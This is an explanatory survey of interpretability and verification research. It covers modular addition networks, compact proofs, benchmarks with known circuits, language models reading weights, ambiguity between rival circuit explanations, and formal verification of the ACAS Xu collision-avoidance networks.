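For n = 113, a 50% chance of a lead of one fifth requires six frequencies, close to the five that Nanda and colleagues found. For n = 1,130 it requires nine. The number grows with the logarithm of n, so multiplying n by ten adds only two or three frequencies. McCracken and colleagues trained networks of several designs on a wide range of n and found the same logarithmic growth. For n = 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies for which the exact theorem works.

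The theorem explains why a few frequencies are enough, but not why some networks learn only a few. The simplest design, with one layer of units and no embedding, learns all n/2 frequencies. Adding an embedding or another layer sharply reduces the number, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. They acknowledge that these networks may be doing something significantly different that everyone has missed.

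### Does the clock ever occur?

In December 2025, several of the same researchers examined the total input to each unit before the unit turns negative totals into zero (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*). These totals should trace a thin ring if the attention layer had already added the angles, as in the clock, and fill a disc if it had only averaged the two points. The researchers tested the trained clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and found a disc nearly identical to the pizza network's.

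They found the same thing in networks they trained themselves, and measured how closely the units' preferences for a and b matched. On this measure, networks with ordinary attention were almost indistinguishable from those with fixed attention. A different design, which keeps the two inputs side by side instead of adding them, produced a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that if each unit's total is a wave in a plus a wave in b, and training treats the two inputs alike, then the totals for one frequency can form a disc or a torus but not the clock's ring. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

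This is strong evidence about the first layer, at least for the designs they tested with n = 59. But Zhong and colleagues had measured differences between their two networks. In the fixed-attention network, for example, the scores responded almost identically to small changes in either input, while in the ordinary network they did not. A shared disc in the first layer does not by itself explain that difference. Not everyone has given up the older account, either. *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a workshop paper from June 2026, still describes modular addition as "fully reverse-engineered" and cites the 2023 work for it.

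### Which revisions corrected mistakes?

If their interventions are sound, Stander and colleagues corrected an error by Chughtai and colleagues, because the two groups made incompatible claims about what the units in the same networks compute. When it appeared, the pizza paper accepted the clock as an account of Nanda's network and showed only that other networks need not work the same way.

The Chinese Remainder account mostly changes the level of description, much as "sort by merging" describes many programs that share no line of code. It covers more networks than the pizza account, but in less detail. Zhong and colleagues could use the pizza account to predict which sums a damaged network would get wrong. The Chinese Remainder account doesn't determine this, because it doesn't specify how the units compute.

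The December 2025 paper again claims to correct an error, but a fairly narrow one. Everybody still agrees about the circles, the small set of frequencies and the general form of the score, which Nanda and colleagues had tested directly with interventions. They had not tested how the network combines the two inputs, and had said only that the attention layer and the units do this jointly. Zhong and colleagues were more specific and treated multiplication in the attention layer as the mark of a clock. The newer evidence contradicts that claim.

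A network can also look patternless because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Earlier studies of networks that multiply modulo n had found a jumble of frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable method than the one for addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock*, the jumble came from analyzing the networks with waves that suit addition. Modulo 7, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their positions in this list, 2 and 3, and read off the fifth entry, which is 5. The researchers ordered the numbers this way for a network trained to multiply modulo 113, and only a few frequencies remained. They concluded that the network turns multiplication into addition.

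### Grading an explanation by what it can prove

None of these papers had an agreed way to measure how much an explanation leaves out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose measuring this by using the explanation to prove a guarantee, such as that the network is right on at least 95% of all possible inputs. They grade the explanation by how close the guarantee is to the network's true accuracy and how much computing it takes to check the proof.

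Running the network on every input establishes its exact accuracy, but this takes a great deal of computation and requires no understanding of how the network works. A guarantee of at least 0% accuracy takes no computation, but it is useless. A good explanation of the network should make it possible to prove a bound close to its true accuracy with little computation.

Gross and colleagues tried this on a different small task, finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 networks, which were right 99.92% of the time on average. The networks had an attention layer and no units after it. The networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower number, then copied the number that received the most.

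The proofs use this explanation to avoid checking all 16.8 million inputs. For example, the order of the four numbers hardly matters, so one proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other that might draw attention away from the largest. For anything the explanation doesn't cover, the proof assumes the worst case.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
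|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Rely on more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes 16 times less computation than the second, but its guarantee is far below what the networks achieve. This is partly because the networks contain small irregularities that look like noise. If nobody knows how the noise in one part combines with the noise in another, a proof has to allow for the worst combination, even if it never happens. Gross and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to the approach.

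A low guarantee can also come from a clumsy proof. Without one refinement in how it handles errors, a proof of the third kind guarantees only 34.9% for about the same amount of computation, although the networks and the explanation are the same. The grade is therefore a lower limit on how good an explanation is. It also doesn't measure human understanding, since a computer might find a short, tight proof that nobody can follow.

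Yip and colleagues applied compact proofs to modular addition, focusing on the units that earlier papers had left unexplained. Zhong and colleagues had run every input and found that these units double the angle. By the standard of compact proofs, this explains nothing about the units, because the check takes as much computation as running them.

Yip and colleagues noticed that each unit responds most strongly to a particular angle and passes on its output at twice that angle. Summing over the units is then like measuring the area under a curve by filling it with thin rectangles, one for each unit. The exact area is

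∫ max(0, cos(u + φ)) cos(v + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2u − v)

where φ runs once round the circle, u = πf(a + b)/n and v = 2πfc/n. The right-hand side equals (2/3) cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n), which is a term of the original score apart from the constant. The formula explains how the units get from half the angle to the whole of it without multiplying the inputs together.

The number of rectangles limits how far the network can stray from the exact area, and Yip and colleagues used this to bound the units' error on all inputs without running the units on each one. The computation needed for the proof grows with the size of the network, not with the number of possible sums. Their standard for success was lenient, requiring only that the error be smaller than the quantity the units compute. But the proof describes what happens inside the step that Nanda and colleagues had skipped, and the pattern held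 in another 150 networks.

People had to write all of these proofs by hand, one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (June 2026) is an attempt to automate the work for language models. A crosscoder is a second learned program that describes the activity in many layers of a network as a combination of features, each of which researchers hope will be meaningful to people. The paper shows how, in principle, to turn any crosscoder into a proof. It also reports that Wu and colleagues' more detailed explanation of networks trained on groups gave a tighter guarantee for a proof of the same length.

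The researchers tried the method on a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. For the model as a whole, the errors were so large that the proof guaranteed nothing. Much of the trouble came from features that affect the same unit at the same time, because a proof that treats features one by one can't account for their combined effect. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty for such overlaps, then kept only the strongest feature at each unit for each word or part of a word. With only those features, the crosscoder recovered 63% as much of the middle layer's contribution as it did with all its features, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. In the last layer, even an ordinary crosscoder with all its features recovered only 13% of the layer's contribution.

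## Tests on systems whose design is already known

The researchers who disagreed about modular addition couldn't check their explanations against a design, because training doesn't produce one. But they can test their methods on a system that people designed, by analysing it as if they knew nothing about it and then comparing their findings with the design. If a method fails to recover the design, there is little reason to trust it on a trained network. A success is weaker evidence, because the trained network may be harder to analyse.

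### A processor studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used standard methods from neuroscience to analyse the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, so a computer could simulate every one of them. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip as it started the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and applied the methods to the results.

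Engineers understand this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers from its registers (small internal stores) to an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would lead towards this description.

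Neuroscientists often study a part of the brain by finding out what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in a processor in turn, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of 1,565 others had no effect. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. The processor isn't organised by game, though. Its transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that any game might use, so a transistor that only Donkey Kong needed in this test isn't a "Donkey Kong transistor".

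They also plotted tuning curves, which show how a cell's activity varies with some property of what an animal sees. They measured how often each transistor switched on at different brightnesses of the latest pixel on the screen. A few switched on much more often at particular brightnesses. Jonas and Kording knew from the design that the five they displayed had no direct role in setting the brightness. The relationship probably arose because brightness and switching both changed as the game moved from one stage to the next.

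The correlations between pairs of transistors were very weak, which suggested that the transistors worked independently. But predictions based on independence were badly wrong about how often many transistors would switch on together. Recordings from brains show the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong coordination in larger groups, and some neuroscientists take it as a clue to how neurons interact. In the processor, this pattern revealed nothing about instructions or adders. Activity averaged over regions of the chip also had rhythms resembling brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation.

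Two other methods were partly successful. One tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict activity in another. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps results, but it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers when the chip ran Pitfall. The other method summarised the activity of all the transistors as six signals, some of which closely followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. The clock and this switching are important parts of the design, but knowing about them is not enough to work out that the chip carries out instructions.

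Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat one operation instead of starting a whole game. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could then have searched for one. Nanda and colleagues had both advantages with modular addition, since their network did only one task and school trigonometry gave them something to look for. The processor study shows that a method can produce orderly, repeatable findings while missing how a system is organised. However, it tested a fairly naive use of each method on ten seconds of each game, so a neuroscientist with better experiments might still succeed.

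### Compiling a program into a network

A processor is not much like a transformer, so interpretability researchers wanted a known design in the form they actually study. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, with no training at all. The programmer writes in RASP, a language restricted to operations that a transformer's layers can perform. This program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

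```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line gives each "x" a 1 and every other letter a 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all the earlier ones. The third averages the ones and zeros over the selected positions. For the input "x a c x", the program calculates:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
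| Letter | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiler turns the first line into a layer of ordinary units and the other two into an attention head, a part of the attention layer that gathers information from other positions. At the third position, the head gives a third of its attention to each of the first three letters, so it computes the average of 1, 0 and 0, which is 1/3. The network keeps 14 numbers for each position, including one for is_x and one for the answer. The compiler labels all 14, so a researcher can check whether a probe finds is_x in the right place. The compiler also adds two layers that do nothing, to fit the standard transformer design, so any explanation that assigns a function to either of them is wrong.

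Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, because each variable has its own place and most of the weights are zero. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained another model to translate compiled weights back into RASP. The model recovered the exact program in more than 30% of tests and a program that did the same thing in more than 70%. The simple form of the weights made this possible, so it isn't evidence that the approach would work on a trained network. Lindner and colleagues say researchers should treat success on compiled networks as a "minimum bar" for a method.

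The researchers also tried to make the compiled networks more realistic by compressing the information at each position into fewer numbers. The counting network worked about as well with six numbers as with 14. A sorting network stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its internal activity no longer matched the original. The original had a separate on-off signal for every possible place an item could go, whereas the compressed network seemed to store the place as a single number. This made the network a little more like a trained one, but the compiler's labels no longer described it exactly.

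### Networks trained to contain a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used training to get more realistic weights while keeping the known circuit. They trained each new network to match a compiled network's answers and its responses to interventions. Suppose the counting network is processing "a x c x", and researchers replace its is_x values with those from "a x x a". The compiled network will now answer 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2, which is correct for "a x x a", and the new network has to do the same. The training also penalises the new network if changing a part outside the intended circuit affects its answer. Without this penalty, parts outside the circuit had performed some of the computation.

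The benchmark contains 86 such networks, and Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks the connections in a network by how likely they are to belong to the circuit. The rankings are scored by AUC, the measure Caruana's group used for pneumonia. Here it is the probability that a random connection in the circuit ranks above a random one outside it. ACDC, which works backwards through the network and removes connections that make little difference, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing (p ≈ 0.0004), which learns which parts to keep. An earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits people had found by hand, hadn't found a clear difference between the two.

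A third method, edge attribution patching, uses the output's sensitivity to small changes to estimate the effect of removing a connection. It did poorly, but a version that averages the sensitivity over several steps was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. This ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. The training left the outputs very insensitive to small changes, which could have put methods that rely on this sensitivity at a disadvantage.

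Later work reports high scores on an extended version of the benchmark. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, trained a program on networks with known circuits and tested it on 16 networks not used in training. Its median AUC was 0.946, and a method fitted separately to each network reached 0.950. These scores are not high enough for a researcher to take the highest-ranked connections as the circuit. If a network has 1,000 connections and 20 belong to the circuit, an AUC of 0.95 means that a circuit connection ranks, on average, below 49 connections outside the circuit.

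Finding a circuit also leaves the work of explaining it. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave AI agents the correct circuits for 84 of the benchmark's networks and asked them to explain the 163 parts. The agents could write code and run experiments. The best results, which came from different models, were:

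| Task | Best score |
|---|---|
| Choose each part's role from five labels | 79% correct |
| Describe what each part does | 0.59 out of 1 |
| Describe what the whole network does | 83% correct |

An agent that always chose the most common label would have got 44% of the roles right. The agents also saw examples of each network's inputs and outputs, so they may have worked out some of the tasks without learning much from the network's internals. The score of 0.59 is therefore probably the best measure of how well they understood the mechanisms. The stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses but often failed to test them properly. Only 52% of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code finished without an error.

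These networks are still tidier than ordinary ones. Each carries out one small algorithm, and the circuits that Khan and colleagues used have fewer than two parts on average. Gupta and colleagues regard the benchmark as a test that methods should pass before anyone trusts them on large models.

The intended circuits may also not be entirely correct. Replacing the values in parts outside the circuit with values from another input hardly ever changed the answers, as the training required. But when Gupta and colleagues set the values to zero instead, some of these parts had a large effect. In one network, zeroing the median outside part changed the answer 75% of the time. Many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it can put a network into a state that no real input produces. Still, even a circuit built in on purpose can pass one kind of test and fail another. For ordinary transformers,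 Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a circuit that is unique or provably correct.

### From weights back to code

A compiler can turn a program into weights. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse, recovering a program from trained weights, with a specially restricted network called the Discrete Transformer. The network stores information as separate numbers instead of overlapping patterns. Each attention head has to learn to copy a single number from one position, and each small group of units usually takes two numbers and returns one. Training starts with soft mixtures of the possible choices and gradually forces the network to settle on one.

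One of their tasks is to say whether the last two digits in a string of zeros and ones are different. A program for this needs only to fetch the previous digit, *b*, and compare it with the current digit, *a*. The formula |a − b| would do, since it gives 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. Zhang and colleagues extract such a program in three steps:

1. They check whether each attention head copies from a fixed distance back, or picks the largest or smallest number in a recent stretch.
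2. They record the inputs and outputs of each group of units, and search for a formula that fits.
3. They work backwards from the final answer, replacing each stored number with the operation that produced it, until only the original inputs remain.

The result is a short Python program. Zhang and colleagues say that the method performs about as well as an earlier one for recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, and that it also handles tasks whose intermediate values are not whole numbers. Some attention heads fitted neither expected pattern, but the researchers concluded that these heads were redundant or had a negligible effect, and that the programs worked without them.

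Zhang and colleagues made the network readable by restricting it before training, as Caruana's group did with its risk curves, so the method can't be used on a chatbot that has already been trained. By changing the restrictions, Zhang and colleagues could also steer training towards different programs that solved the same task.

### Asking a language model to read the weights

A language model might be able to read ordinary weights directly. Ahmed (2026) writes that Takehi and colleagues reported, in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read a small network's weights and name the game it had learned to play. They also reported that GPT-6 Astra raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of the weights.

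In November 2026, Ahmed tested whether the model Claude Opus 5.5 could read the weights of small networks that classified pictures. Each network had about 125,000 weights, and Claude saw all of them as text, rounded to three decimal places. It had no tools and couldn't run the network, and the prompt left out the names of the dataset and the classes.

Some of Claude's analysis was impressive. It worked out that one network had stopped training after about three steps. It also recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of photographs in ten classes, and noticed that outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 formed one group and the other six formed another. In CIFAR-10's usual class order, the first group is the vehicles and the second is the animals.

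Ahmed then renumbered the outputs of one network, moving the vehicles to 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the new grouping but misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted, because it was still relying on the usual order. When Ahmed scrambled the weights within each layer's arrays, which left the network unable to classify anything, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. Claude also misidentified a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy as one trained on animal photographs. If Ahmed had tested only networks with CIFAR-10's usual order, Claude's reliance on memory would have looked like understanding.

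Most of these results come from single runs of one model without tools, so they don't refute the report about Astra. In the game test, Takehi and colleagues had labelled what the network's inputs represented, and in several other tests the model could run code. Ahmed tested only whether the model could read weights, and a successful edit could be useful even if the model found it by searching, without understanding the network.

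### Rival explanations that pass the same tests

More than one explanation can pass a test even when the researchers make no mistakes. Suppose either of two attention heads can do the same job alone. One researcher keeps the first head, disables the second, and finds that the network still works. Another does the reverse and gets the same result. Both researchers now have a circuit that passes the test, but each circuit contains a different head. If a developer relies on the first explanation and removes only the first head to stop some unwanted behaviour, the behaviour will continue.

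A single circuit can also fit several procedures. The counting network can be described as computing the fraction of letters that are "x", or as computing the fraction that aren't and subtracting it from one. Swapping values between inputs would not distinguish these descriptions, because both predict the same answers. This ambiguity is fairly harmless, since a programmer could use either description to predict and repair the network. It is more serious if two explanations agree on every input researchers have tried but disagree on others.

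*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that the problem is general. One algorithm can correspond to many circuits, and one circuit can correspond to many algorithms. The ambiguity arises whether researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network, or find a circuit and then interpret it. Passing a test is therefore not enough to rule out rival explanations, just as the first tests of the modular addition network left open how it combined its inputs.

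Sun and Toneva suggest asking the easier question of whether two networks work in the same way, without having to identify what that way is. Their method makes altered copies of each network that should still use the same procedure as the original, then checks whether a network's internal activity is more like that of its own altered copy or that of the other network. The pair scores 1 if each is equally likely to be closer, and 0 if the network's own copy is always closer.

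Researchers tested the method on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and used the InterpBench technique to make 100 networks from each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Similarity scores were high between networks made from the same solution, averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The method therefore distinguished networks that gave nearly identical answers, and its scores also showed that some of the different solutions were related.

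Sun and Toneva then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that the families used different circuits for this. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If the comparison is reliable, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to one many times its size. But they would still have to find the explanation by other means, and they must already know which parts lie outside the circuit to make the altered copies.

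### The search for the smallest circuit

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that performs the task, because a circuit that includes most of the network explains very little. Finding that circuit is harder than testing a proposed one. Connections affect one another, so a researcher can't always judge them one at a time and may have to compare sets of them. A network with only 40 connections has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sets.

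Sun and Toneva, citing Adolfi and colleagues (2025), say that this kind of analysis requires too much computation to be practical on larger models. Proving properties of a network can be hard for a similar reason. Hardness results usually concern the worst case, so fast methods may still work on many actual networks, though they can miss the smallest circuit.

Suppose head A can do a job alone, while heads B and C can do it only together. If a method tests one head at a time and happens to start with A, it will discard A, because B and C can still do the job. It then has to keep both B and C, although the smallest circuit was A alone.

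## Aircraft collision avoidance and proof without a full explanation

Researchers can sometimes prove what a network will do without finding a circuit in it. The best-known example comes from the systems that warn pilots of other aircraft. Engineers have built these with hand-written rules, with a computer-calculated table, and, in research on drones, with neural networks trained to imitate such a table.

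### TCAS and its accumulated rules

The hand-written version is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. The US Congress made it compulsory after collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986 killed 226 people (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*). All large passenger and cargo aircraft now carry it.

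TCAS starts from a calculation that anyone can follow:

time to closest approach = range / closing speed

If two aircraft are 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots (nautical miles per hour), they have 5/600 of an hour, or 30 seconds. The formula works badly at low closing speeds. Two aircraft half a mile apart and closing at 20 knots have 90 seconds, but a turn by either could bring them together much sooner. TCAS uses a fixed distance in such cases, according to slides from the FAA, the American regulator. It also calculates how soon the aircraft will be at the same height. If they are 600 feet apart vertically and converging at 1,500 feet a minute, this will take 24 seconds. TCAS tells the pilots to climb or descend only if the horizontal and vertical checks both indicate a threat.

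TCAS chooses between climbing and descending by calculating where each would lead, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest rate that gives enough.

The details are much harder to follow. Kochenderfer and colleagues, whose laboratory helped develop TCAS, describe many rules of thumb and settings that compensate for noisy sensors and differences between pilots. Other rules determine when to strengthen, weaken or reverse the advice, and how to handle several aircraft at once.

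In 2002 two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew also descended because an air traffic controller had instructed them to. Reversing the second crew's advice would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not do this. Engineers later wrote a change for this situation, and an FAA booklet lists better reversals among the improvements in version 7.1. But Kochenderfer and colleagues thought that such patches could not make the system robust, because the rules still assumed that pilots would respond in one particular way. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, call the logic "difficult to modify". As with MYCIN, the rules did not include all the reasons for them, and the team working on a successor had to collect the design requirements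 and the motives behind them.

### ACAS X, a table computed from a model

For the successor, ACAS X, people write a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond. They also set penalties, with a very large one for a near collision and small ones for disturbing the pilots or reversing earlier advice. A program then finds the advice with the lowest expected penalty for every situation, working backwards in time from the moment of a possible collision.

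Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert a penalty of 10 (both numbers are invented). An aircraft is level with an intruder, one step before they would meet. Without an alert, it has a 60% chance of staying level and colliding, so the expected penalty is 600. If the advice is to climb, the pilot has a 10% chance of responding too late to avoid a collision, so the expected penalty is 10 + 100 = 110. The program enters "climb" and 110 in the table. It then uses 110 as the penalty for reaching this situation when it evaluates situations one step earlier. This method, dynamic programming, covers up to 10 million situations in about ten minutes on a desktop computer. The table takes up about 300 megabytes.

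The table is computed, not learned from data, although MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a web page from a computing centre in Massachusetts, describes the method as machine learning. Engineers used records of real flights to build and test their assumptions, but they did not fit the table to examples of good advice. Its entries follow from the model and the costs as strictly as MYCIN's conclusions followed from its rules.

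Even so, no person chose the entries, and some of them surprised people who had worked on TCAS for many years. In one plot from a simplified model, the table delays its alert when the two aircraft are at nearly the same height. The designers could explain from the model that one aircraft may soon drift above or below the other, so waiting avoids both unnecessary alerts and advice that would have to be reversed. The same plot shows no alerts in the last five seconds, because the simplified model assumed that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond. When the designers allowed for faster responses, later alerts appeared.

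Engineers repair such a table by changing the model or the costs and computing the table again. In simulations, ACAS X cut the risk of collision by 47% compared with TCAS and gave 40% fewer alerts. But it gave over a third more alerts to aircraft approaching parallel runways, which Kochenderfer and colleagues traced to their having left these approaches out of the model. The cause of a fault in TCAS could be anywhere in its rules. However, changing one cost in ACAS X can alter advice anywhere in the table, so the team had to repeat its simulations after each round of changes.

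### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table needed more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 networks to reproduce the table's scores, and together they fit in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has about 13,000 weights and 300 hidden units. It receives the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds, and scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

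Few learned programs come with such a complete set of right answers. But the table has entries only for selected distances, angles and speeds, while a network also gives answers for every value in between. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue in *Reluplex* that no number of such tests can show that a network never gives bad advice between the tested points.

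### Proof by cases

The networks' hidden units use the operation that turns negative totals into zero, called a ReLU:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A ReLU unit is complicated only because it has two cases. If its total is positive, it is "on" and outputs the total. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. Each case is linear, so once every unit's case is fixed, the whole network is a linear formula, and standard methods can find its largest and smallest values.

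Take a network with two units and the output max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x). Suppose somebody claims that the output never exceeds 2 for any x from −1 to 2. There are four cases:

| First unit | Second unit | When this happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | x from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| On | Off | x from 1 to 2 | x, so at most 2 |
| Off | On | x from −1 to 0 | 1 − x, so at most 2 |
| Off | Off | Never | None |

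The claim is true for every x in the range, including all the values that nobody will ever test.

With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It searches for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property, and at first allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its total. It repairs these inconsistencies one by one, and splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough, because each remaining unit could then only be on or only be off. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property is proved.

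One property says that if an intruder is close, almost directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network will never output "clear of conflict". In symbols:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v₁ ≥ 980 and v₂ ≥ 960,

then score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores

Here ρ is the distance to the intruder in feet, θ and ψ are the intruder's direction and heading in radians, relative to the aircraft's own heading, and v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the aircraft and the intruder in feet per second. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks that Katz and colleagues tested, in about eight hours in total. They did not test the three networks for cases where the two aircraft would stay vertically separated for at least a minute.

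The proof is less reassuring than it sounds, because at those speeds the aircraft would meet in less than a second and a turn would hardly matter. Other properties covered situations where the network's advice is more useful. For example, Reluplex proved that one network will output "strong left" for a slow intruder between 2,000 and 7,000 feet away, even if the previous advice was "weak right".

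Not every property held:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | False for 35 |
| With large vertical separation, the network never outputs a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| With large vertical separation, and after "weak left", it outputs "weak left" or "clear of conflict" for certain positions of the intruder | 1 | False |

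The last failure was a real fault. Reluplex found an input for which the network's output differed from the table's, confirming a problem already seen in simulations, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining. The 35 failures in the second row turned out to be acceptable, because people had misjudged what the property should be. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so "clear of conflict" can score badly after an instruction to turn.

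None of this required explaining how the networks work. Katz and colleagues call the structure of large networks incomprehensible to humans. The compact proofs for small arithmetic networks used an explanation to shorten the calculation, but Reluplex needs only the weights and the property to be proved. An engineer can use it to pass the fourth test of understanding, proof, without being able to say what any of the 300 units does.

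### Is a network easier to check than a program?

In one theoretical sense, it is. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever prints 7. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

The reason goes back to Turing, who had shown that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints 7. Given any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints 7. The new program prints 7 exactly when P stops, so we could use the checker to decide whether any program stops, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

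A fixed ReLU network always stops after the same number of steps. It also has a finite number of cases, so a computer can in principle settle any property made of linear inequalities by checking every case. However, Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete. A computer can easily confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but nobody knows a method that finds counterexamples quickly for every network, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

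The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle of this kind has many conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can check one condition:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

This gives 0 if all three statements are false and 1 otherwise. A network can add up the results for all the conditions, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when that sum can equal the number of conditions. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution, which is a famously hard problem.

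Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure for all programs, but it does not rule out a proof about a particular one, and engineers can write aircraft software so that it always finishes. The theorem therefore does not make hand-written software harder to verify in practice. Engineers also know what the software's parts are for, which helps them divide a proof into manageable pieces. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the verification of conventionally designed systems as successful and the verification of networks as an open problem.

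### Network verification in 2025 and 2026

The competition compares verifiers every year. In 2025, eight teams took part on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 ranking covers 13 tools, tested on 30 sets with 3,618 questions. The sets still include the ACAS Xu networks. The largest network has 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

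Much of the progress comes from estimating bounds before splitting the problem into cases. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, encloses each unit between straight lines and carries the resulting bounds through the network. In the example with two units, for x from −1 to 2, the first unit is never above the line ⅔(x + 1) and the second is never above ⅔(2 − x). The two lines add up to 2, which proves the claim without examining any cases. If the bounds are too loose to prove a property, the tool splits the problem and tries again on each part.

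A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, though. The competition's vision transformers, which take images as input, have only about 70,000 weights. Their designers made them shallow and narrow because ordinary ones are very hard to verify. The competition's versions classify about 60% of their test pictures correctly, and verifiers only have to prove that the answer stays the same when no pixel value changes by more than 1/255.

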